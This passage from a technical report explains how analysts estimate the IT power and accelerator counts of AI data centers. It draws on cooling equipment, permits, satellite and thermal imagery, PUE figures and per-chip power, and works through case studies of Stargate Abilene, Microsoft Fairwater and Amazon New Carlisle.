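That range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so the comparison is a weak test of its accuracy at a new site. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, this means an 80 percent chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

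Manufacturers' specifications imply that larger errors are possible, since a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on the operating conditions its owner chooses. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, apparently not counting cases where it mistook one type of equipment for another.

### Generators and turbines

The backup generators listed in a site's air permit application provide a second estimate. *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* (Barnes, 2025), a presentation by a permitting consultant, puts the main generators at 2 to 3 megawatts each, so a hundred of them could supply 200 to 300 megawatts. The generators also have to keep the cooling running during an outage, so their total capacity should be compared with facility power.

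Spare generators can make this estimate too high. Most data centers use "n+2" redundancy, meaning two generators more than the load requires, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025). If a building needs 20 generators and has 22, its power would be overestimated by 10 percent. If the operator instead divided the load into blocks that each need four generators and gave each block two spares, the overestimate would be 50 percent.

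An estimate based on backup power can also be too low. Epoch AI has found sites whose backup power is much lower than their peak load, and says this is increasingly common among the largest AI data centers.

Permits also describe plans, which can change. In Virginia, approval lapses if construction does not start within 18 months. A permit may cover only part of a campus, because Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality generally treats facilities at least a quarter of a mile apart as separate sources of pollution.

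Some data centers run on their own gas turbines, which also need air permits. In April 2025, an environmental group photographed 35 turbines from the air at Colossus 1, the first Memphis data center of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The city's mayor said only 15 were running. Thermal images taken about two weeks later showed more than 30 running, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The county permitted 15 turbines that July, as Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports, so the permit would have been a poor guide to the power xAI was using in April.

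The permit for Colossus 2 covered 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, but only about 20 were supplying the site when Mississippi's regulator approved the permit, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. If the turbines are similar in size, those 20 could supply nearly 600 megawatts.

### Signs that equipment is running

Installed cooling equipment may be idle, so analysts also look for signs of operation. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI looked for colored smears on the cooling-tower fans at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Spinning fans produce these smears because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and the blades move in between. Epoch AI also used water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside as evidence.

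A running building can still be partly empty, so Epoch AI multiplies the chip capacity of the Horinger buildings by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding data center district. Satellite images could not have provided that figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the campus's IT power from 184 to 170 megawatts, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

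Thermal cameras detect heat directly. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, covering its cooling systems and substations. The owner mines bitcoin there, so a strong heat signal does not by itself indicate AI chips.

### Stargate Abilene

Unusually good evidence is available for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, also called Stargate Abilene. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the eight-building campus, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI collected six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports and others from its own calculations based on cooling and chips. Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy and consistent value, which puts the whole campus at about 1,180 megawatts. The lowest and highest estimates would put it at 1,110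 and 1,520 megawatts.

Other public figures allow a similar comparison:

- insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) reports a floor area of 980,000 square feet for the first two buildings and up to 50,000 Nvidia "GB200 NVL72s" in each building.
- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes two substations, of 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt. It also quotes an Oracle executive who said in September 2026 that the six buildings delivered so far represent 618 megawatts, which Epoch AI interprets as IT power.
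- Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, found on-site gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts in permit documents.
- Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, found an average of about 1.6 kilowatts of facility power per square meter of floor at 403 large US sites.

The chip calculation below assumes 140 kilowatts per 72-chip rack, the rating Lockwood gives for a Microsoft site with the same hardware. It then adds 14 percent, Epoch AI's figure for IT equipment outside the AI servers. Where the starting figure is IT power, the table multiplies it by 1.4, Epoch AI's default peak PUE for sites outside the largest cloud companies.

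| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's statement | 618 MW ÷ 6 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Planned chips | 50,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 | 155 MW |
| Crusoe's campus total | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| Substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| Floor area | 45,500 m² × 1.6 kW | 73 MW |
| On-site gas turbines | 360 MW ÷ 8 | 45 MW |

The first four results are within 8 percent of one another, but they are not independent. Crusoe developed the campus for Oracle's chips, and the substations probably follow the same 1.2-gigawatt plan.

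The turbine figure is low because the campus also draws power from the grid. Floor area gives half the likely value because, as Guidi and colleagues warn, AI buildings have more power capacity per square meter than older data centers. Abilene has about 3.2 kilowatts per square meter, at 147 megawatts per building. Floor area works better for the ordinary sites in Guidi and colleagues' sample, where the average site has 40 megawatts. Their model, trained on floor area, climate and grid region, had an average error of about 8 megawatts on held-out sites.

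The chip calculation depends on what Crusoe meant by 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, and 50,000 racks would need about 7 gigawatts for the servers alone. A GB200 is a module with two chips, and 50,000 modules would need about 310 megawatts of facility power. Epoch AI finds that companies using this phrase usually mean single chips. The other evidence supports that reading because none of it comes close to 310 megawatts per building.

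Substation capacity is also an uncertain guide to a site's power. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged the 200-megawatt substation sufficient for the first two buildings, although it estimates their facility power at about 300 megawatts. The gas turbines beside the buildings may have supplied the rest.

The images were less reliable for timing. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, and Epoch AI had expected them to be operational by April 1. On April 22, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, which matches the IT power of only two buildings, so Epoch AI moved its expected date to late May. An analyst who went by the buildings' appearance in April would have counted twice the actual operating capacity.

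Part of the current estimate has the same weakness. Epoch AI's total of 824 megawatts of IT power includes Buildings 7 and 8, which make up a quarter of the campus. Epoch AI assumes they opened around November 1 because Building 3 took seven months to open from a similar stage. Oracle gave no opening date for them in September.

### Microsoft Fairwater

Epoch AI made its largest published error in reading cooling equipment at Fairwater, Microsoft's AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building its size. It later learned that the equipment was a set of air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water.

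The fans are easy to confuse with those on a cooling tower because they are about as large. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes a sealed liquid loop cooled by 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts Building 1's IT power at 369 megawatts. If all 172 fans serve that building, each handles roughly 2 megawatts, compared with 15 for the slightly smaller fans in Omaha.

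The page bases its Fairwater estimate on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and assumptions about chips. It does not list the cooling model as evidence, so the revised number lacks the check that cooling equipment provides at other sites.

Other evidence about Fairwater is conflicting. SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone data on energy projects, flew a thermal drone over the site in August 2026, two months after Microsoft declared the first facility fully operational. Only some sections of the main cooling array were warm, which SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) interprets as partial or rising load. The drone detected no strong heat from a second, longer hall with cooling units on its sides. This may be the long, air-cooled building that Lockwood describes as holding storage and ordinary processors. If so, the lack of strong heat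 there is weak evidence about the AI chips' load.

SynMax lists the two halls at a combined 114 megawatts, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. It does not explain how it got that number, and the thermal images cannot show which figure is right because they do not measure megawatts. The regional grid operator, MISO, planned for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, which suggests Epoch AI's higher figure is closer. But MISO's number is also well above the 900 to 1,000 megawatts of facility power that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the first two buildings.

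Forecasts for the full campus have changed even more. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected 3.3 gigawatts from four buildings by late 2027, and described this estimate as more speculative than Epoch AI's other estimates. Epoch AI now expects 2.26 gigawatts of IT power from eleven buildings in 2028. Microsoft has since redesigned the later phase, so only part of the change reflects errors in the original estimate.

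### Buildings without visible cooling

The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside, even though each building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power per square meter.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana uses this kind of cooling. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the site's power from permits, images and outside reporting. It generally treats a building as operational about five months after the roof is complete, if the generators also look finished.

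The estimate assigns about 57 megawatts to each of the first 16 buildings. If that number is wrong, the same error applies to all 16 instead of averaging out. Amazon provided a partial check in October 2025, when the head of its cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI considers this consistent with the seven buildings it had counted as operational.

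For the next 14 buildings, Epoch AI uses an air permit filed in May 2026 that suggests the campus will expand to 2.3 gigawatts of facility power. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 1.92 gigawatts of IT power, close to Epoch AI's projection of 1.925 gigawatts for 2028.

### Which evidence to use first

When several kinds of evidence are available, an analyst can compare them case by case or follow a fixed order. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* uses a fixed order for its inventory of 9,946 data centers. It ranks nine methods for determining a site's power and uses the highest-ranked one available, even if another gives a larger result.

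To estimate a site's power, the study prefers reported IT power and validated site power, then the number of racks multiplied by typical power per rack, then server-room area multiplied by power per unit of area, and then building data and partial rack data. Only if all of these are missing does it multiply the number of accelerators by IT power per accelerator. It uses a power figure with an unclear meaning as a last resort.

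Epoch AI considers chip counts more reliable than cooling equipment, though harder to obtain. The study has no method based on counting cooling units. Its order of methods suits a large inventory of mostly ordinary data centers, where area and rack data are easier to find than chip counts. For estimating AI compute, a reliable chip count should come first, because converting it to power and back would add error.

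Abilene illustrates the difference. With Oracle's statement available, the study's order would lead to a good estimate. If only floor area and the planned chip count were known, an analyst following that order would choose floor area. That gives 73 megawatts per building at the density of ordinary data centers, while the chip count gives 155. A density typical of AI buildings would reduce the gap, but the analyst would need to know that density first.

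A fixed order also hides disagreement between sources. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* holds directly observed power figures constant in its uncertainty analysis, so its 5th-to-95th percentile range for the electricity use of AI data centers in 2024, 54.8 to 59.1 terawatt-hours, leaves out any errors in those figures. Some of these errors would cancel across many sites, but they can be large at a single site. Epoch AI's highest estimate for an Abilene building was 37 percent above its lowest.

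## From site power to IT power: cooling, losses and non-AI load

A power estimate is of little use unless the analyst knows which kind of power it describes. Galaxy, a digital-asset company that also develops data centers, calls its Helios campus in West Texas a 1.6-gigawatt site, based on the power the campus has approval to use. CoreWeave has leased 800 megawatts of "gross power" there, which Galaxy equates with 526 megawatts of "critical IT load". Galaxy has delivered only the first phase so far, with 200 megawatts of gross power and 133 megawatts of IT power. Structure Research's *CoreWeave leases triple-digit MW data centre capacity from Galaxy Digital* (2025) mentions a 200-megawatt private substation for those 133 megawatts, so "gross" probably means the size of the grid connection.

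### Four readings of "1 GW"

An announcement of "1 GW" can refer to on-site generators, the grid connection, facility power or IT power. The table below converts 1 GW under each reading. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, the Helios ratio of grid connection to IT power, and an owner who keeps a quarter of the on-site generators as spares. As in the earlier example, it also assumes that each accelerator needs 1,800 watts of IT power and that all the IT power goes to AI.

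| "1 GW" refers to | Calculation | IT power | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | as stated | 1,000 MW | 556,000 |
| Facility power | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.4 | 714 MW | 397,000 |
| Grid connection | 1,000 MW × 526 ÷ 800 | 658 MW | 365,000 |
| On-site gas generators | 1,000 MW × 0.75 ÷ 1.4 | 536 MW | 298,000 |

The highest count is 1.9 times the lowest. Solar power would widen the range much further. Newkirk and colleagues simulated a site in Albuquerque that runs 100,000 H100s on solar panels and batteries. Peak solar output there is about eight times the site's load, because the panels also have to charge the batteries for the night, so a gigawatt of panels would support about 125 megawatts of facility power.

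Summing a site's on-site generation capacity and its grid connection capacity can count the same load twice. In S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), Charley Daitch, who runs the developer Rowan Digital Infrastructure, describes on-site power as a bridge to the grid. Once the grid connection arrives, the gas generators run very little. A site with a gigawatt of each may therefore have only one gigawatt of load.

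### Where the rest of the power goes

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy a facility uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, usually over a year. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour used by IT equipment requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and electrical losses (*Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*). The share of energy that reaches IT equipment is 1 divided by the PUE, or 83 percent at 1.2 and 71 percent at 1.4.

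Some of the power turns into heat on the way to the servers. In the conventional layout that Newkirk and colleagues model, electricity crosses the campus at 34,500 volts, and transformers step it down to 480 volts at the data hall. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system that keeps the servers running until the backup generators start. The UPS in their model converts all the power from alternating to direct current and back, losing a little in each conversion.

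Cooling usually takes more power. Pumps circulate liquid that carries heat away from the chips, and fans outside pass the heat to the air. When the weather is too warm for this, chillers cool the liquid with electric compressors. Engineers call operation without chillers "free cooling".

Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities. They found that current systems can achieve a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08 at best, with free cooling all year. About 0.02 of the overhead comes from the UPS, power distribution and lighting, and 0.05 to 0.06 from cooling. Many sites have a higher PUE. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) cites a simulation in which cooling and ventilation use about 15 percent of facility power at the selected peak. That implies a ratio of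 facility power to IT power of about 1.18 if everything in the server room counts as IT.

### Why capacity calls for peak PUE

A site's power supply has to power the servers and the cooling together, even on the hottest afternoon of the year. Annual PUE averages that afternoon with winter nights, when cooling needs little power. Converting site capacity to IT capacity therefore requires peak PUE, the ratio of the first to the second.

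*Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) simulates an efficient liquid-cooled site hour by hour in Virginia and in Texas. The annual PUE stays below 1.05, but the hourly value often exceeds 1.15 in hot weather and can stay that high for 5 to 12 hours a day over several months. A 100-megawatt supply could support about 95 megawatts of IT power at the annual PUE of 1.05, but only about 87 at a peak of 1.15.

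Google's published figures show the same pattern. *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports that its campus in Storey County, Nevada, which cools with air alone, had a PUE of 1.14 for 2025 and 1.22 for the third quarter. The Henderson campus, in a hotter part of the state, cools by evaporating water and had a PUE of 1.09 for the year and 1.12 for the third quarter. The third-quarter figures are still averages, so they don't show PUE during the hottest hours.

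The choice between air and water cooling can matter more than the climate. Ren and colleagues cite a technology company that found a peak PUE of 1.35 with dry cooling in Central Europe and 1.10 with evaporative cooling. A 100-megawatt supply would support 74 megawatts of IT power with dry cooling and 91 with evaporative cooling.

Ren and colleagues also estimate that using evaporative cooling at every US data center built after 2023 could free 10 to 30 gigawatts for computing by 2030, enough for 15 to 45 million H100s. That is 667 watts per chip, which is less than the H100's TDP of 700 watts and leaves no power for the rest of the server. At about 1,060 watts of server power per chip, the maximum in Newkirk and colleagues' model, the same power would supply 9 to 28 million H100s.

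Some designers plan for less than the worst hour of the year. Newkirk and colleagues use the 99th percentile of hourly PUE, which the site exceeds for about 88 hours a year. Their design for 100,000 H100s has a ratio of 1.23, or about 1.17 without its 5 percent reserve. Planners can also underestimate cooling power, as Ardestani and colleagues found in one part of a Meta data center, where it briefly exceeded the planning estimate in summer.

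An operator could also install more servers than the power supply can support in summer and slow them down on hot days. Dividing site power by peak PUE would then underestimate the number of chips. Ren and colleagues describe this strategy as uncommon so far.

Peak PUE may fall as chips tolerate warmer coolant. Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation accepts water at up to 45 °C. Zhang and colleagues calculate that at this temperature, dry coolers could work without chillers for at least 99.5 percent of the year on 77 percent of the world's land. The remaining hours, up to 44 a year, are probably the hottest. A site that keeps chillers for those hours must still reserve power to run them, so its annual PUE would improve more than its peak PUE.

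### Published values and their samples

The most widely quoted PUE figures come from Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers. Its *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators for their annual average PUE. A simple average of the answers gives a small server room as much weight as a giant campus, so Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) also weights them by capacity. Epoch AI cites an Uptime figure for large sites and SemiAnalysis's assumption about leased data centers. For its separate database of GPU clusters, it uses a 2023 value from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

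| Ratio | Type | Sample or basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Annual, measured | Google's large data centers, 2025 |
| 1.14 | Annual, national study | Specialized US AI sites in 2023, Lawrence Berkeley |
| 1.35 | Assumed | Typical leased site with H100 or GB200 chips, SemiAnalysis |
| 1.36 | Annual, survey | 2026 answers weighted by capacity, Uptime Institute |
| 1.44 | Annual, survey | Sites of 30 MW or more, Uptime Institute |
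| 1.45 | Annual, survey | Respondents' largest sites in 2026, Donnellan and colleagues |
| 1.52 | Annual, survey | All 644 answers in 2026, Donnellan and colleagues |
| 1.2 | Peak, default | Largest cloud companies, Epoch AI |
| 1.4 | Peak, default | All other owners, Epoch AI |

The survey averages are probably too high for a new AI campus because they include many old and small buildings. *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) reports a PUE below 1.5 at 67 percent of sites above 20 megawatts, compared with 37 percent of sites below 1 megawatt. Large sites are also improving faster. *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms* (Davis, 2024) gives a capacity-weighted average of 1.47 for 2023, so it has fallen by 0.11 in three years, while the simple average fell by 0.06, from 1.58 to 1.52.

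Epoch AI's default peak ratio of site power to IT power, 1.4, comes from averaging Uptime's 1.44 and SemiAnalysis's 1.35, neither of which was measured at peak. The default is too high for new sites because Uptime's sample includes older buildings, and too low for hot days because it is based on annual averages. These errors partly offset each other, but nobody has published enough peak measurements to show by how much. A 500-megawatt facility would have 417 megawatts of IT power at a ratio of 1.2 and 357 megawatts at 1.4.

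Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters mistakenly uses annual PUE to estimate peak power. It multiplies the chips' rated power by an overhead for other equipment and then by a PUE derived from the Lawrence Berkeley study. For the same IT power, a ratio of 1.4 gives 23 percent more facility power than the study's 1.14. Analysts should put the two Epoch AI datasets on the same basis before combining them.

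*Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon's cloud business funded, offers a plausible reason for the lower cloud-company default: a company that controls both the servers and the building can design them together. A landlord has to cool whatever equipment its tenants bring. But Davis warns that cloud companies also run work in leased buildings with higher PUEs. The choice of ratio should therefore depend on who designed the building, even when a cloud company leases it.

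A high PUE at a new site may only mean that the building is partly empty, since transformers, lights and some fans draw power however few servers are running. Google's London campus had a PUE of 1.26 in early 2026, the highest on Google's list, and London's weather is unlikely to be the cause at that time of year. A PUE measured in a partly empty building is a poor guide to its PUE once full.

### What counts as IT power

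PUE depends on where the operator draws the line between the building and the IT equipment. Fans inside a server count as IT even though they do no computing. Cooling equipment built into racks, such as the air-assisted liquid cooling that Meta uses, also counts as IT.

Vertiv, which sells power and cooling equipment, studied the effect with Nvidia by modeling one data center under several cooling designs. *Understanding the limitations of PUE in evaluating liquid cooling efficiency* gives the results for a fully air-cooled design and for one that removes 75 percent of the heat with liquid. Values marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes it reports.

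| | Air cooling | 75% liquid cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 1,693 kW | 1,693 kW |
| Server fans | 168 kW | about 34 kW |
| IT power | 1,860 kW | about 1,726 kW |
| Facility power | 2,563 kW | about 2,301 kW |
| PUE | 1.38 | about 1.33 |
| Facility power ÷ power for computing | 1.51 | about 1.36 |

The change cut facility power by 10 percent with no loss of computing, but PUE fell by only 3 percent because the fan savings also reduced IT power. The last row is total-power usage effectiveness (TUE), which excludes fans and similar equipment from the denominator. DatacenterDynamics' *Is PUE too long in the tooth?* lists server power supplies and voltage regulators among the other parts TUE treats as overhead. Power supplies can waste 5 percent or more of the electricity they receive, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) In Data Centers?*.

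Warmer coolant can lower PUE while raising the total power a site uses. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduces the work of the chillers but makes the servers draw more power, so the temperature that minimizes PUE does not always minimize energy use.

The boundary doesn't bias a conversion as long as PUE and IT watts per accelerator come from the same cooling design. An analyst who took IT power from Vertiv's air-cooled case and PUE from its liquid-cooled case would expect 2,480 kilowatts of facility power for this amount of computing. The liquid-cooled site needs 2,301 kilowatts, so the analyst would underestimate the number of chips there by about 7 percent.

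### Redundancy and reserved capacity

Data centers have spare equipment to keep them running when something fails, so adding up the ratings of all the equipment overstates their usable power. The H100 server that Newkirk and colleagues model has six power supply modules of 3.3 kilowatts each, two of them spares. Their combined rating is 19.8 kilowatts, 2.3 times the server's maximum draw of 8.5 kilowatts. Similarly, a site with two separate 500-megawatt lines that can each carry the full load has 500 megawatts of usable power rather than 1,000.

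Owners also secure more power than they ever expect to draw. Guidi and colleagues use an illustrative factor of 1.30 for contingency and headroom at large US sites. In their formula, site capacity is 1.30 times maximum IT power, so multiplying the factor by a peak PUE would count cooling twice. The factor falls between Newkirk and colleagues' 1.23 and the 1.5 at Helios.

Galaxy does not explain why its ratio is so high. Cooling alone could account for it at an inefficient site, but new large sites routinely report an annual PUE of 1.3 or less, according to Uptime Institute. Some of the first phase's 200 megawatts may therefore be reserve. If Galaxy later used part of that reserve for more servers, IT power could rise without any change in the grid connection.

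### AI's share of IT power

IT power runs websites, databases and storage as well as AI, which still uses the smaller share worldwide. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that servers built for AI will use 31 percent of data center electricity in 2026 and overtake conventional servers in 2027. That total includes cooling, so AI servers' share of IT energy alone would be higher, about 42 percent at Uptime Institute's capacity-weighted PUE of 1.36.

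An AI share of 42 percent would be far too low for a campus built for AI and could be too high for an ordinary cloud site. The 500-megawatt facility with a peak PUE of 1.4 has 357 megawatts of IT power. At 1,800 watts per accelerator, it holds about 179,000 accelerators if the AI share is 90 percent and about 83,000 if it is 42 percent. For a mixed site, the uncertainty from the AI share is much larger than the uncertainty from PUE.

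Power per rack helps to distinguish AI from non-AI load. Only 24 percent of the operators in Uptime's 2026 survey had any racks of 30 kilowatts or more. Donnellan and colleagues found that business software such as databases was the main reason for dense racks below 50 kilowatts, while AI training and scientific computing were the main reasons above that level. A hall designed for 130 kilowatts per rack is therefore very likely to hold AI or scientific machines, but one designed for 40 kilowatts might not. Cryptocurrency mines add no AI compute, however much power they draw, because their chips perform one fixed calculation and can't run AI models.

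### Why national totals are not AI capacity

451 Research, a part of S&P Global, estimates that the US grid supplied about 64.4 gigawatts to data centers in 2025, up 25 percent in a year. The figure covers the largest cloud companies' sites, leased data centers and cryptocurrency mines. S&P Global's forecasts of this demand include cooling and lighting as well as IT equipment.

The number also can't be an average like those in annual energy statistics. Gartner puts the electricity use of all the world's data centers in 2025 at 447 terawatt-hours, an average of 51 gigawatts. 451 Research gives a higher figure for the United States alone. That figure is probably closer to peak demand than to average draw, though cryptocurrency mining may explain part of the difference.

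If all 64.4 gigawatts were facility power for AI, they would support 49 million H100s at Newkirk and colleagues' 1,310 watts per chip. If AI servers instead received Gartner's 31 percent share, they would have about 20 gigawatts, enough for 19 million H100s at 1,060 watts of server power each. The second estimate is still only a rough illustration, because Gartner's share is a worldwide forecast for 2026 and refers to energy rather than power.

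The total also leaves out some AI capacity because it counts only grid power, and several of the largest AI sites have run on their own gas turbines. Growth in the total is no better a measure of new AI capacity. When a company such as Core Scientific converts a bitcoin mine into an AI data center, the country gains AI chips, but the grid may supply the same amount of power as before.

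## Watts per accelerator: servers, networking and storage

The next step is to divide the IT power for AI by the IT watts per accelerator. For recent Nvidia hardware, that figure is 1.5 to 2 times the chip's TDP.

### From chip to site for the GB200

The 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack work as a single large server, and each has a TDP of 1,200 watts. Epoch AI uses three multipliers to calculate a whole site's power from that number.

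| Level | Multiplier | Watts per GPU | Added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (TDP) | | 1,200 W | 1,200 W |
| Server (the whole rack) | 1.53 | 1,836 W | 636 W |
| All IT equipment | 1.14 | 2,093 W | 257 W |
| Facility | 1.4 | 2,930 W | 837 W |

The GPU itself gets about 41 percent of facility power. The last multiplier is Epoch AI's default peak PUE.

The first multiplier, server overhead, covers everything in the rack except the GPUs. Nvidia's *Hardware* lists 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two Grace processors, ordinary processors that run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs. Each tray also holds solid-state drives, four network cards for traffic between racks and two more for storage and management. Nine more trays hold the switches that connect the 72 GPUs to one another. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50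 volts, losing some energy as heat. The overhead excludes the GPUs' own memory because it sits in the same package as the chip and the TDP already includes it.

Grace processors account for about a quarter of the 636 watts. Lenovo, which sells a newer version of the rack with the same processors, lists the TDP of each processor as 300 watts. Two GPUs share each processor, so it adds 150 watts per GPU.

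The second multiplier, IT overhead, covers equipment outside the GPU racks. Epoch AI took it from the SuperPOD, Nvidia's standard design for a cluster of eight GB200 racks. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists InfiniBand switches for traffic between racks, Ethernet switches for storage and management, and machines that supervise the network. Customers add storage systems from other suppliers.

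### How much power a GB200 rack needs

Epoch AI's server overhead of 1.53 implies 132 kilowatts per rack, but Nvidia puts a rack's consumption at approximately 120 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis gives 123.6 kilowatts, including power-conversion losses, and about 132 kilowatts for a variant that spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks. The chip calculation for Abilene used the Microsoft rating of 140 kilowatts. Rack figures of 120 to 140 kilowatts correspond to server overheads of 1.39 to 1.62.

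Some of these numbers may describe the most power a rack can receive rather than the power it draws. The rack has eight 33-kilowatt power shelves, and half are spares, so the other four can supply exactly 132 kilowatts.

A comparison with the GB300, the next version of the rack, also favors the 120-kilowatt figure for the GB200. RDP's *GB300 NVL72*, a hardware vendor's page, lists a TDP of 1,400 watts per GPU, and Lenovo lists a TDP of 135 kilowatts for the rack. Subtracting the 72 GPUs leaves 34 kilowatts for everything else. For the GB200, the remainder is also 34 kilowatts if the rack draws 120, but 46 if it draws 132. Both racks have the same number of processors and switch trays, so the GB200's other equipment should not need a third more power than the GB300's. The comparison isn't conclusive, because RDP puts the GB300 rack at only 120 kilowatts.

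Figures for whole clusters agree better. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows 1.2 megawatts for eight GB200 racks and their network, storage and management equipment, or 2,083 watts per GPU. Epoch AI's figure of 2,093 watts is within 1 percent of this, but Epoch AI drew on the same design. Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* plans for 48 GPU racks at 130 kilowatts each and 48 support racks at 14 kilowatts each. That works out to 2,000 watts per GPU and an IT overhead of 1.11.

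Server overhead and IT overhead must come from the same set of figures. Dividing Nvidia's 1.2 megawatts by eight racks of 120 kilowatts gives an IT overhead of 1.25. Combining that with Epoch AI's server overhead of 1.53 would give 2,295 watts per GPU, 10 percent more than Nvidia's cluster figure.

### The H100

Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 GPUs and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts (Nvidia, 2023). That is 1,275 watts per GPU, or 1.82 times the H100's TDP of 700 watts.

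The 10.2 kilowatts cover the server but exclude the cluster's network and storage. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the power figures in its database of GPU clusters, uses the same 1.82 but describes it as including network switches and storage. Nvidia's design guide shows how much the server figure leaves out, because it lists the peak power of every component in a cluster of 127 servers with 1,016 GPUs.

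| Component | Peak power | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 127 servers | 1,295.4 kW | 1,275 W |
| 48 switches connecting the servers | 82.6 kW | 81 W |
| 16 switches for storage | 27.5 kW | 27 W |
| Storage | 21.6 kW | 21 W |
| Management servers and switches | 15.0 kW | 15 W |
| Total | 1,442.1 kW | 1,419 W |

The IT overhead is 1.11, and each H100 needs 1,419 watts of IT power, about twice its TDP. Multiplying TDP by 1.82 alone underestimates the IT power of such a cluster by 10 percent.

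At a peak PUE of 1.4, the all-in figure is about 1,990 watts per accelerator, roughly 50% more than the 1,310 watts in Newkirk and colleagues' design for 100,000 H100s. Their figure is lower because the design assumes a maximum server draw of 8.5 kilowatts instead of Nvidia's 10.2, leaves out the equipment between servers, and has a more efficient cooling system. The difference in server draw matters most, accounting for a factor of 1.2.

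### Values for recent chips

The table below gives the power per accelerator at each level for recent chips. "Est." marks values based on a general multiplier or an indirect calculation. The all-in column assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, except for Amazon's Trainium2, where it assumes 1.2, Epoch AI's default for the largest cloud companies. The lower all-in value for Vera Rubin comes from a supplier's design.

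| Accelerator | TDP | Server or rack power per accelerator | IT watts | All-in watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1,275 W | 1,419 W | 1,990 W (est.) |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,200 W | 1,670–1,840 W | 2,090 W | 2,930 W (est.) |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,400 W | 1,875 W | 2,170 W | 3,040 W (est.) |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2,300 W (reported) | 3,150 W | 3,590 W (est.) | 4,340–5,030 W (est.) |
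| AMD MI300X | 750 W | no figure | 1,310 W (est.) | 1,830 W (est.) |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 W | no figure | 2,440 W (est.) | 3,410 W (est.) |
| Amazon Trainium2 | no figure | no figure | 800 W (est.) | 960 W (est.) |
| Google TPU v7 | no figure | no figure | no figure | over 1,000 W (est.) |

The earlier examples assumed 1,800 watts of IT power per accelerator, which is between the figures for an H100 and a GB200. The same power capacity supports about 40 percent fewer Vera Rubin GPUs than GB200 GPUs, so an analyst who doesn't know the generation can't get a reliable chip count. Vera Rubin GPUs are much faster, which makes up for the smaller number.

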